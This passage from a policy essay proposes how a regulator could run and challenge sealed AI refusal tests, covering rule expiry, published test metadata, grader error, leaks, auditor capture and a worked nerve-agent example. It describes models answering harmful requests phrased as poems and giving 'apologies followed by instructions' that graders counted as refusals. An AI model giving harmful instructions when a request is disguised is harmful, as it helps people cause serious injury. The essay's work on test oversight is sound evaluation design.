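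An expiry date would help by making the regulator justify keeping a rule. Tests become less informative as models improve and developers learn what the tests reward. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues found little guidance on when to retire a test, and warn that an outdated one can exaggerate or hide a model's abilities. A 98% threshold, for example, no longer separates careful companies from careless ones if nearly every model on sale refuses 99.9% of the requests.

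Some failures will come to light only when someone gets hurt. The regulator should have to review the rule after any serious incident of a kind the test was meant to catch, and say whether the sealed test included anything similar. One incident does not show that the rule is bad, since a model that gets a million harmful requests a day could answer 20,000 of them, or 2%, and still meet the standard. But the regulator would have to defend that number in public, and might find that the test had left out stalking.

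### What a sealed test can publish

Some tests have to stay secret, but their makers can still reveal a good deal about them. MLCommons (2026) argues that its methods should be open even though the official prompts for its AILuminate benchmark are private. The benchmark's 12 hazard categories are already public. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why it was included, and to track how much of the set qualified people have reviewed. It could publish totals from these records without revealing any prompts. NIST, the American standards agency, also tests models on hidden data but publishes its evaluation plan, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

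Error rates deserve more attention than they usually get. MLCommons cites research that traced 44% to 61% of the variation in language-model safety measurements to disagreement between graders over individual items. Testers should also say how many labels people rechecked. In the refusal test, a random check of 200 labels would miss all six wrong labels about a quarter of the time, so finding no errors in that check would not show that every label was right.

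If a tester published its retired prompts, anyone could check them against the original seal. But MLCommons retires prompts when they no longer distinguish between models, so the retired prompts may be a poor guide to the ones still in use. The tester should therefore also publish a few current prompts, chosen by public lottery, and replace them.

Outsiders could also check a result by running a practice test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes one that uses the practice prompts and a grader anyone can download. It should give broadly the same results as the official test in most cases, so a researcher could run it on a model that had passed. A bad score would be a real warning, but a good one would prove less because the developer may have trained on those prompts. Companies can also take an online practice test that uses the official grader, but they may use the results only internally.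 The public should learn how many times a company practised before its official attempt.

### Cost, delay and abuse

A challenge doesn't have to cost much. At two minutes each, an advocate could read all 985 "refusals" in about 33 hours. New tests and a hearing would add to the cost, but the total should still be far below that of even an AAL-1 audit. Only challengers with reproducible evidence could trigger a review, so the regulator would not have to pay for one after every verdict.

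Delay is more serious, because companies replace models every few months. Short deadlines would help, and the existing verdict could stay in force during the review unless the evidence pointed to immediate danger. A company would then gain nothing by dragging out its appeal against a "fail", and a critic could not take a model off the market just by filing a complaint.

Every additional person who reads the evidence makes a leak more likely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining secure enclaves, confidentiality agreements and strict procedures for outside evaluators. An advocate would usually need the requests and answers but not the model's weights, so a leak would spoil a test without exposing the weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting "canary" data in a test so the tester can later check whether a developer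 has trained on it.

Capture is harder to prevent, because few people understand these systems and they often know each other. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models. An advocate might hope to work for the company or auditor she is challenging. The usual remedies are waiting periods between jobs, public registers of financial interests, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

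Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has raised the idea that "auditees can pay but not select". Similarly, a levy on developers could fund advocates, and a public lottery could assign them. Such arrangements will be needed more from 2028, when Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers.

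A competitor might also challenge a verdict to delay a rival's product or learn its secrets. The advocate would reduce the risk of exposing secrets, because she would read the evidence and the competitor would get only a gist. The EU regulation restricts what a company's outside advisers may do with the file and requires them to tell the Commission if they join a competitor within three years of the investigation. Challengers should have to disclose who is funding them, and those who repeatedly file baseless complaints could pay the cost. But a regulator should not reject a complaint just because a competitor made it, since competitors often know where to look for problems and a dangerous answer is equally dangerous whoever finds it.

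### The refusal test with a right to challenge

Suppose the regulator publishes a draft of the 98% rule and invites comments. A researcher points out the problem with nerve agents, so the regulator adds the minimum of 16 refusals out of 20 for each hazard. It also sets the rule to expire after a year.

The model that answered 15 of the 20 nerve agent requests now fails. The regulator tells the company which hazard caused the failure, and the company asks for a technical advocate. She reads the 15 answers and finds that two contain only advice to call the emergency services. The tester should have counted them as refusals, but that raises the model's score on nerve agents only from 5 to 7. She explains this to the company without revealing the requests. The company retrains the model and submits it for a fresh test.

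The new version refuses 985 requests, with its 15 failures spread across many hazards, and passes. The researcher then sends it her own 500 requests, and it answers 30 of them, which is enough to start a review. An advocate reads the 985 answers counted as refusals and finds that six are apologies followed by instructions. The adjudicator reads those six, agrees, and corrects the count to 979. The regulator withdraws the pass and publishes the reason, while the requests stay sealed.

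Suppose instead that the labels were all right and the advocate kept looking. She notices that the researcher wrote many of her requests as poems and that the sealed test contained none. The advocate orders the tester to rewrite 100 sealed requests in verse, and the model answers 34 of them. The "pass" stands for now because the tester applied the rule correctly, but the regulator has to reconsider the rule. The regulator tells the company about the poems immediately and the public a month later, whether or not the company has fixed the model by then.
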